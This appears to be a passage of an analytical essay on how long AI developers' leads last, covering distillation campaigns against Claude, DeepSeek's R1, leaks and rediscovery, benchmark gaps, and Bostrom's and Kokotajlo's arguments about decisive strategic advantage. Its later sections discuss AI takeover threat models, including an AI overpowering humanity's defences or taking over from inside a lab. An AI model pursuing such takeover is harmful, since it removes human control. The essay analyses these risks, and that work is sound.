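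However much distillation saves, it gives the follower the leader's answers without explaining how to build a better model. A company that relied on distillation alone would have to wait for the leader's next model before it could make its own. It might not stay behind on every task. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, which Lambert attributes partly to how well Anthropic had distilled Opus into it. But Anthropic had access to Opus's internals and training methods, which a follower would lack.

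### The complaints of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and said the companies had gained access through resellers.

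In June Anthropic sent US lawmakers a letter complaining about Alibaba. In it, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger totals.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
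| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. The Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion at a comparable stage of training, so this was enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may also have mattered, though Lambert dismissed them as negligible. On his assumption, they contained up to 3.75 billion tokens, about as many as Epoch AI thinks it takes to distill R1. But DeepSeek split them among several purposes, including grading answers and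 rewriting politically sensitive ones.

The September figures probably overstate the amount of distillation because they include exchanges made for other purposes. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and sent back its answers, and that Alibaba used Claude to help with its AI research. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the exchanges ended up in training data.

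On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on what its title calls "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" by Chinese developers against American ones. The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". This claim is much stronger than Anthropic's counts can support, and it conflicts with the views of Lambert and Beren, who both have technical reasons for thinking that most of the work comes after distillation.

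The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 looks doubtful. When US officials made the same charge in July, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, leaving fifteen days to train a frontier model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply and reports that outside experts complained of a lack of evidence. Lambert also thinks the dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 influenced K3. Anthropic's own September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The evidence that Moonshot used older Claude models is considerably better.

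The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Moonshot declined to comment in September. China's commerce ministry called the advisory "groundless" and a pretext for monopoly (*China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, The Straits Times). It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Some American companies partly agree. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse normal distillation with unauthorised extraction (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, Caixin, 2026).

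These replies mostly concern whether the practice is wrong, but how much it helps matters more here. Anthropic is not neutral on how much it helps. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions on China. Anthropic also argues that Chinese progress owes a good deal to distillation and therefore does not show that the restrictions have failed.

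### How a seller can resist

A developer can ban suspicious accounts, check customers' identities and hide the model's detailed reasoning, which is the most useful part for training a student model. Anthropic does all three. The agencies also suggest that developers vary their models' answers, limit the depth of the reasoning or quietly send suspects to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Honest customers mistaken for suspects would get a worse product.

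Followers have adapted quickly to new models and stronger defences. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's computer security abilities, which Anthropic had protected more strongly, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Protecting a model achieves little if a rival sells a similar one with weaker protection.

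Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. Withholding a model is therefore the surest defence against distillation, but the developer loses the income from selling it widely.

### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1. Both companies have published enough to roughly separate what OpenAI disclosed, what DeepSeek inferred, and what DeepSeek had discovered on its own.

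OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model's scores rose with more computing power. It also published several examples of the model's reasoning, but it did not disclose its data, its algorithm or how it scored the model's attempts. Davidson thinks the announcement and the graph of performance against computing power by themselves made such systems much easier to reproduce.

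Outsiders had to infer the scoring. Two popular guesses were that a second model graded each step of the reasoning and that the system searched through a tree of possible steps, as game-playing programs do. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither worked well. It had more success with a simpler approach. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. DeepSeek first applied this to a model that had seen no prepared examples of reasoning, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

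The algorithm was DeepSeek's own. It had published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in February 2024, seven months before the o1 announcement. The model answers the same problem several times, and each answer's reward *r* becomes a score relative to the group:

*A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answers then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning behind the correct answers more likely. Older methods needed a second large network to estimate how good each answer was, and GRPO saves computation by doing without one.

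DeepSeek may also have copied some of o1's behaviour. OpenAI accused it of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, and the agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train V3 and R1, which it built on V3. But at least eight of the twelve models the agencies list as sources came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they could only have helped with later versions, and o1 is not on the list. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train V3 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained some.

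DeepSeek probably got a direction from OpenAI's announcement and worked out most of the method itself. Distillation might have improved the finished model, but the method DeepSeek published works without o1's answers. A Berkeley group reproduced the basic effect within days, in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. Moonshot published its own reasoning model, also trained by reinforcement learning, on the same day as R1.

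Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of its speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This ratio is not comparable to Mansfield's finding that imitation cost on average 65 percent as much as innovation, because Mansfield counted everything from applied research to launch, while the estimate for R1 leaves out failed experiments. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million leaves them out too, because it covers only the training of V3. The agencies object that it also omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

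The four months are also misleading because they count only from OpenAI's announcement of o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which later press reports linked to o1. Measured from that report, OpenAI's lead was about fourteen months. If OpenAI had kept using the method privately instead of announcing o1 about ten months into that period, DeepSeek would have had less reason to pursue the approach when it did.

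### Stolen weights and released weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Someone who steals the weights has the complete system at its current level and needs only enough computers to run it. The leading developer can protect the weights by limiting how many people and machines can access them, but this slows its own research somewhat.

Stolen methods are less useful than stolen weights at first, but more useful later. Suppose capability doubles every six months. A thief with only the leader's weights matches the leader today, but a year later the leader is four times as capable. A thief with the leader's methods and equal computing power needs perhaps three months to train a model. If it can then improve the methods as fast as the leader does, it stays three months behind, and the leader remains about 1.4 times as capable. The advantage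 of stealing methods over weights would shrink if the stolen model were a good AI researcher, because it could help the thief work out the missing methods.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer can't take back. Followers can also see the full probabilities behind each answer, which makes the 2015 form of distillation possible. DeepSeek also published R1's training method, so followers got both the system and much of the knowledge they needed to improve it. After R1, several other Chinese developers released open models, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it abandoned its commitment to closed ones.

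Knowledge released this way can reach other developers indirectly. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used data from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 model to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's behaviour may have reached an American competitor legally through China.

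Open releases mostly come from followers, whose best models trail the frontier by a fairly steady lag in Epoch AI's data. These releases therefore help weak followers catch up with strong ones more than they help anyone catch up with the leader. They could also stop. Meta moved away from open releases and then partly back, and Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed.

### Independent rediscovery

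Even perfect secrecy cannot stop a rival from having the same idea. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The best-known cases include calculus and natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent application reached the US patent office on the same day as Elisha Gray's notice describing a similar device. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that most discoveries would be made more than once if news of the first did not spread, because scientists often drop a project when they see someone else's result in print.

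Lists like this are weak evidence about how long a secret lasts, and cases of secret research are a better test. Ogburn and Thomas were looking for duplicates, and many of the people on their list had read the same books and letters.

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical way to encrypt messages with a key that its owner can publish. GCHQ kept it secret. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method in 1977, so the agency's lead lasted four years. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and also kept it secret. Shamir and Eli Biham published it in 1990, sixteen years later. IBM's secret probably lasted longer because fewer people were looking for it. A 1976 paper had made public-key encryption a well-known open problem among cryptographers,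 while few academics in the 1970s were studying how to break ciphers of the type IBM designed.

AI today is much closer to the first case. Several well-funded laboratories work on the same problems with similar chips and designs, and they test their models on many of the same benchmarks. They have also learned from the same papers, but if the best laboratories stop publishing, they will have less knowledge in common and rediscovery may take longer. Besides not publishing, a leader can do little to prevent rediscovery except slow its rivals' research, for example by buying up chips or hiring their best people.

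Even if a leader stops every leak, its lead on a discovery lasts only until a follower rediscovers it. Suppose a follower would hear about a discovery after 12 months on average, or rediscover it after 24, with a constant chance each month in both cases. The two rates add, so the average wait is 1/(1/12 + 1/24), or 8 months. If the leader stops every leak, the average wait rises to 24 months.

If research ran ten times faster everywhere while people talked and changed jobs at the old pace, a follower relying on leaks alone would still wait 12 months, equal to 120 months of progress at the old speed. Rediscovery alone would take only 2.4 months, equal to the same 24 months of progress at the old speed as before. With both, the average wait would be 2 months, equal to 20 months at the old speed.

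The result depends on the followers' research speeding up too, which would presumably require AI researchers nearly as good as the leader's. If only the leader's research ran ten times faster, the followers would still need 24 months to find each discovery on their own, and in that time the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in 240 months. Leaks at the old rate would cut the wait to 8 months, but the leader would still be ahead by what used to take 80 months.

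## How far ahead the leading developer is, set against the length of a takeoff

If a follower learns of a discovery some months late, the importance of the delay depends on how much the leader can do in those months. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether the first project to go through a takeoff would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and his answer depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader has almost certainly finished before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects probably go through it at the same time. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

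Suppose the leader is four months ahead, nothing leaks, and both projects go through the same takeoff, which multiplies capability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate. The 1,000 is arbitrary, but we need some such number to turn months into a gap in capability. If the takeoff lasts *T* months, and *T* is more than four, the leader is 1,000^(4/*T*) times as capable as the follower while both are in it.

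| Length of takeoff | Leader's progress when the follower starts | Follower's progress when the leader finishes | Largest gap in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | finished 16 weeks earlier | not started | 1,000 times |
| Six months | two-thirds | one-third | 100 times |
| Five years | 7 percent | 93 percent | 1.6 times |

The assumption of steady growth favours the follower, because if growth speeds up during the takeoff, the same four-month lead gives the leader a larger advantage near the end than at the beginning. The lead in time can also change while the lead in ideas (the number of useful discoveries the follower lacks) stays the same.

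A project's head start matters most at what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which a system's own work contributes most of its further improvement. Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, that most of the system's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. A project is therefore unlikely to build up a huge lead before that point.

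Even a gap of 1.6 times might be dangerous. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that to gain a decisive advantage, an AI needs only enough skill at some form of attack to overcome humanity's defences, plus the means to rebuild afterwards. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in biological weapons, for example, could be enough. In the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano accepted that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Sotala's scenario seems most plausible when the defenders have no comparable AI, but in a five-year takeoff they would have one that was only slightly worse.

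### Earlier technology races

Bostrom uses past races for nuclear weapons, missiles and spaceflight to gauge how large a leader's head start usually is. For six of these races, the table gives the time between the first successful test, flight or deployment by the United States and that by the Soviet Union.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
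| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | 5 years |

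All of these gaps were longer than a one-week takeoff and shorter than a ten-year one. But their length depends a good deal on what counts as catching up. In August 1953, nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union tested a weaker bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The first American in space flew for fifteen minutes without entering orbit, and the United States took another nine months to match Yuri Gagarin's orbital flight.

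A long lead also doesn't guarantee domination, since the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first and chose not to use them for conquest, so nobody knows what a more ruthless government could have achieved. Grace thought it plausible that the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, but noted that the country was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group would have found domination hard.

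### The measured gaps between AI developers

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to put language models on a single scale, although few of them have taken all the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model of capability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D* gets this score:

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

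A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and *α* controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by fitting the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI rescales the capabilities to produce the index.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place then changed hands 17 times, and the median stay was about seven weeks. After GPT-4, o1 held the top place longest, for just over three months.

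These figures show how long individual models stayed in the lead, and a company can overtake its own model. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5.5 Pro exactly seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 instances of the lead passing from one company to another, over a longer period. Several companies have clearly been close enough to take the lead from one another, but the number of changes doesn't show how far behind the others were.

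In late May 2026, Epoch AI's best scores were 159.4 for OpenAI, 156.6 for Google, 156.2 for Anthropic and 155.1 for Meta. OpenAI had gained about 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one a month, so Meta was roughly four months behind at that pace. This estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI's ranges for the two companies' best models, 155.8 to 167.5 for OpenAI and 151.5 to 163.7 for Meta, mostly overlapped.

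Open-weight models trail by more. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best of them had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. An earlier study had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of repeated estimates. When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

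The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. So the same data can give a lag of four, six or eight months, depending on how one converts scores into time. In a six-month takeoff, the follower would start before the leader had finished if the lag were four months, but not if it were eight.

More recent scores don't show one developer far ahead. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By November, newer models from the same two companies, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, held the top two places.

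### What these figures miss

Outsiders can only score the models they can test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so o3's lead over its followers is four months longer if measured from the announcement. These delays cancel out only when developers hold their models back for the same time. If the leader waits six months and its follower waits one, a follower that appears to be four months behind is actually nine months behind. An unreleased model can also speed up its owner's research before anyone outside knows it exists, and this matters more as AI systems do more of a laboratory's work.

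The delays may be getting more uneven. As the previous section described, Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from the general public. Epoch AI says its estimate of how far open models lag may be too small, because leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so Epoch thinks their developers may tune them more aggressively to public ones.

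Benchmarks also have ceilings. If *α* is 1 in the equation above, a model that goes from matching a benchmark's difficulty to exceeding it by one unit raises its score from 50 to 73 percent. Going from four units above to five raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, a difference that a few errors in the answer key could hide. Ho and colleagues also warn that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of new, very hard benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. Measurement is therefore often poorest at the frontier, where the size of the lead matters most.

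A single number also can't capture a model's strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that required understanding images, while Google's models did the reverse. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but not in software engineering. AI research involves a lot of programming, so the top model on the index might not be the one that speeds up research most.

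A high score may also be a poor guide to performance on real work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). A follower that matches the leader's score after four months may have relied on distillation, and it may lack the lessons from failed experiments, internal tools and computing power that the leader is already using to build the next model. The follower's lag in research ability could therefore be longer than its lag in scores, or shorter if it has good researchers and has only been slow to get chips.

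### Do leads come from computing power or secret ideas?

If leads come mainly from computing power, even perfect leaks would leave much of the gap in place.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two causes using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and fitted this equation:

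*ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β log₁₀(computing power) + period effect + company effect + residual*

The period effect represents progress that the whole field shares. The company effect, or "secret sauce", represents whatever makes one developer consistently better than another at the same level of computing power. Mertens and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.79, so ten times the computing power multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

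Across all the models, computing power explained 32 percent of the variation in scores and company effects about 14 percent. Nearly half the variation was specific to individual models, and the equation did not explain it. Computing power was much more important at the frontier. The best score rose from 30.2 percent in the first period, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6 percent in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That is a gain of 2.5 on the equation's logarithmic scale. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold, which by itself would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and company effects 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was less efficient than is typical for OpenAI's models.

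Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power. This is plausible, but the comparison explains why the frontier moved over about a year and a half, not why one developer is ahead of another on a given day.

The company effects are better evidence on that question, but they are very imprecise for the companies that matter most. Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest effects in the study. Each needed about 60 times less computing power than small developers to reach a given score, but neither had the best model, and Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers of smaller models tend to be more efficient. The same calculation gives a factor of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic, 6 for Google and 2.3 for DeepSeek. The standard error on OpenAI's effect is nearly as large as the effect, so we can't tell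 from the data whether OpenAI had better methods than Google.

Restricting the sample to large models from major developers raises OpenAI's advantage over Meta from about 2 times to about 31 times, but leaves its advantage over DeepSeek at 4 or 5 times.

The study could understate the role of secret ideas for other reasons too. It leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, which was probably the best-known case of a private method giving a developer a lead. Adding them makes progress at the frontier depend less on computing power, though computing power remains the largest factor. The equation also gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period. If a company made an important discovery in 2024 and its rivals copied it six months later, most of the benefit would end up in the residuals or in shared progress. The method is therefore bad at detecting short leads based on secrets,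 which are the kind that leaks would end. The computing power figures for several closed models are also outside estimates, although Mertens and colleagues got similar results without those models.

Computing power is unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gaps between American companies may be changing more quickly. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, if the faster-growing company began with half its rival's computing power, it would need about 2.4 years to catch up, which is longer than secrets seem to last in this industry.

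### How fast a follower can catch up with less computing power

A follower needs less computing power than the leader used to reach the same level, because better methods and data keep reducing the amount required. This reduction is called catch-up algorithmic progress. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year and the follower has 1/*k* of the leader's computing power, it reaches the leader's present level after *ln k / ln r* years.

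Estimates of *r* differ widely. Older work on training language models put it at about 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates: Epoch AI's halving time of about eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 a year, and a figure of about 3 from a study of prices. Mertens and colleagues found 7.5-fold shared progress between their first and last periods, or about 3.5 a year. Oddly, all of it came between the first and second periods.

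Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 6 a year from the capabilities behind the ECI. They used three generations of Meta's Llama to measure how much extra computing power improves models that share the same methods. They then subtracted the effect of computing power from the progress of the best models and attributed the rest to better methods and data. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. Llama 2 alone gives 4 a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

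MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures the decline more directly. For each of several levels on another combined index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computing power than any earlier model. The median rate across levels is 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights is nearly 60×. Allowing for other evidence, the author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

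Part of the disagreement is about what to count. MIRI includes everything that helps a latecomer, such as distillation and training after the main run, while Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out. MIRI's broader definition is more relevant to a follower trying to keep up, but it also counts any tuning to benchmarks and ignores the extra computing power that reasoning models use when they answer. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the study with Ho, criticised MIRI's method as unreliable but agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up. Epoch AI, reviewing the evidence, calls progress very fast and the estimates "incredibly uncertain".

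How much less computing power a follower needs also depends on which leader it is compared with. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored slightly higher on the ECI than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and on Epoch AI's figures used about 86 times less computing power. It scored slightly lower than OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and used about 11 times less. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the contrast illustrates how much easier it is to catch up with a company that spent heavily on an inefficient model than with one that built an efficient model.

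The table applies the formula to a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power. In the last column, the follower also triples its computing power each year.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Months to reach the leader's present level | Months if the follower's computing power also triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 13 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 10 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 7 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 5 |

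The measured lag of four to six months for open models fits best with the faster rates, though some of those models' developers have more than a tenth of the leaders' computing power. The leader can get further ahead than the table shows, because it keeps advancing while the follower catches up to where the leader was.

In a six-month takeoff, few companies could build a large data centre in time. A follower would mostly have to rely on chips it already had or could rent or buy. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it would need about seven months to reach the point where the leader started, even at the 60-fold rate. The takeoff would end before it got there, unless its own AI researchers sped up its progress or the leader's new discoveries kept reaching it.

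## What happens to a lead when a project keeps its discoveries secret

A leading project can try to stay ahead by hoarding its discoveries, keeping them from rivals while still reading what others publish. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way even in a soft takeoff, and he put the chance at 30 percent or more. In January 2021 he announced that a central step of the argument was wrong. Correcting it changes how much a leader could gain from secrecy.

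Kokotajlo was writing about the ability to take over the world, which a project might have and never use. He worried that an AI with goals of its own might take over from inside the leading project, but he didn't expect a group of people to conquer anything. He also thought a project with a trustworthy AI might use this ability to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

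### The argument of 2019

Kokotajlo starts from the claim that a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era. To make this more precise, he borrows Elo ratings from chess. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

so a gap of 400 points means winning about 91 percent of the time, if we ignore draws. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below all the other countries combined, which would have given them about a 15 percent chance. More generally, he thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of thirty years before.

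These ratings are only his own judgement expressed as numbers, and he says he is not a historian. His examples are mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. These examples show that new weapons beat old ones, but not that one country could occupy and hold all the others.

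For a takeoff 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, he shortens the required lead proportionally, to 3 years at the slower speed and 0.3 years at the faster.

Finally, the leader has to keep such a lead. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to continue at roughly the ordinary human rate, and he doesn't expect the pressure to earn revenue to rise 10 to 100 times either. His example was DeepMind, which in 2019 had never made a profit and, by his figure, was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought a leader backed by patient investors, a rich parent company or a government could last about five years.

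In his scenario, the leader begins one year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut this to six months midway through the transition. He says those six months equal 15 to 150 years of progress in the industrial era. That is too high, because he assumes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in that era, which makes six months equal to 5 to 50 years. The leader would pass his thirty-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

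### Leading without out-innovating the world

Kokotajlo built a toy model to show that a project could get far ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, which people had told him it would have to do. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and chooses whether to publish each one for everybody to use or hoard it for itself. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most usable ideas, no matter how small its share of the world's research.

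Suppose the world makes 1,000 discoveries a year. Project A makes 12 of them and project B makes 10, and both keep their discoveries secret, while everyone else publishes the remaining 978. After five years A can use 4,950 ideas, B can use 4,940, and everyone else can use 4,890. A's lead over B grows by two ideas a year, even though A makes only 1.2 percent of the discoveries. If each new idea also speeds up research, as it would in an intelligence explosion, the lead grows faster.

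So a project can lead without innovating more than the rest of the world. But ten ideas out of nearly five thousand may not be worth much, and the argument went wrong on this point.

### The lead in ideas and the lead in time

Kokotajlo explained the error in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"). He had confused the lead in ideas with the lead in time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. In the example above, A is ten ideas ahead of B, but B gains 988 ideas a year, so it reaches A's present total in less than four days.

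When progress speeds up, the same number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead. Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ideas, which is a three-year lead. A thirty-year lead would take 3,000. If progress speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the leader's 300 ideas give it a lead of only 0.3 years. The 2019 argument requires a lead of three years instead of thirty at this speed, but three years of progress is now 3,000 ideas. The leader therefore still needs ten times as many secret ideas as it has.

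Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

He illustrates the point with two identical cars that accelerate along the same ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. The same happens when every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind supplied 90 percent of the first car's acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

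Suppose the leader starts with 200 ideas and the follower with 100, and the leader's stock doubles every year. Each project makes its own discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has. In one case, no research is public, and in the other, nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research that the follower can also read.

| | Lead in ideas at the start | Lead in ideas after five years | Lead in time at the start | Lead in time after five years |
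|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hoards everything | 100 | 3,200 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Nine-tenths of new ideas are public | 100 | 141 | 7 months | 12 days |

Kokotajlo said that many readers had criticised this part of the 2019 essay, but that as far as he could tell none had found the actual mistake. Some thought he was now conceding too much, since a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage. He agreed that it could, but said the reasoning now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely research is spread, the harder it is for anyone to get far enough ahead.

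One reader asked whether the ability to take over the world should depend on a lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo thought it might. He had started from a lead in time, assumed that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, and guessed by how much. If the threshold is instead a fixed lead of 3,000 ideas, a speed-up helps the leader only if it adds secret ideas faster than they leak.

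### Adding leaks

Neither version of the toy model includes a rate at which hoarded ideas escape. A simple equation can add one, though it is only an illustration and not something Kokotajlo proposed. Let *D* be the lead in ideas. Each year the leader gains *a* more ideas than the follower gets without leaks, and a fraction *L* of the gap leaks:

*dD/dt = a − L·D*

While the gap is small, few ideas leak and it grows. It stops growing when leaks cancel the leader's new secrets, at *D = a/L*. Starting from a gap of *D₀*, the lead after *t* years is

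*D(t) = a/L + (D₀ − a/L)·e^(−Lt)*

With *a* = 10 and *L* = 0.5, an idea stays secret for two years on average, longer than the 12 to 18 months in Mansfield's survey. The lead settles at 20 ideas. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, including leaks, the leader is 0.2 years ahead, or about ten weeks.

| | Leader's extra ideas per year (*a*) | Fraction leaking per year (*L*) | Follower's ideas per year | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
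|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 years |
| Discovery ten times faster, leaks unchanged | 100 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 years |
| Discovery and leaks both ten times faster | 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 years |

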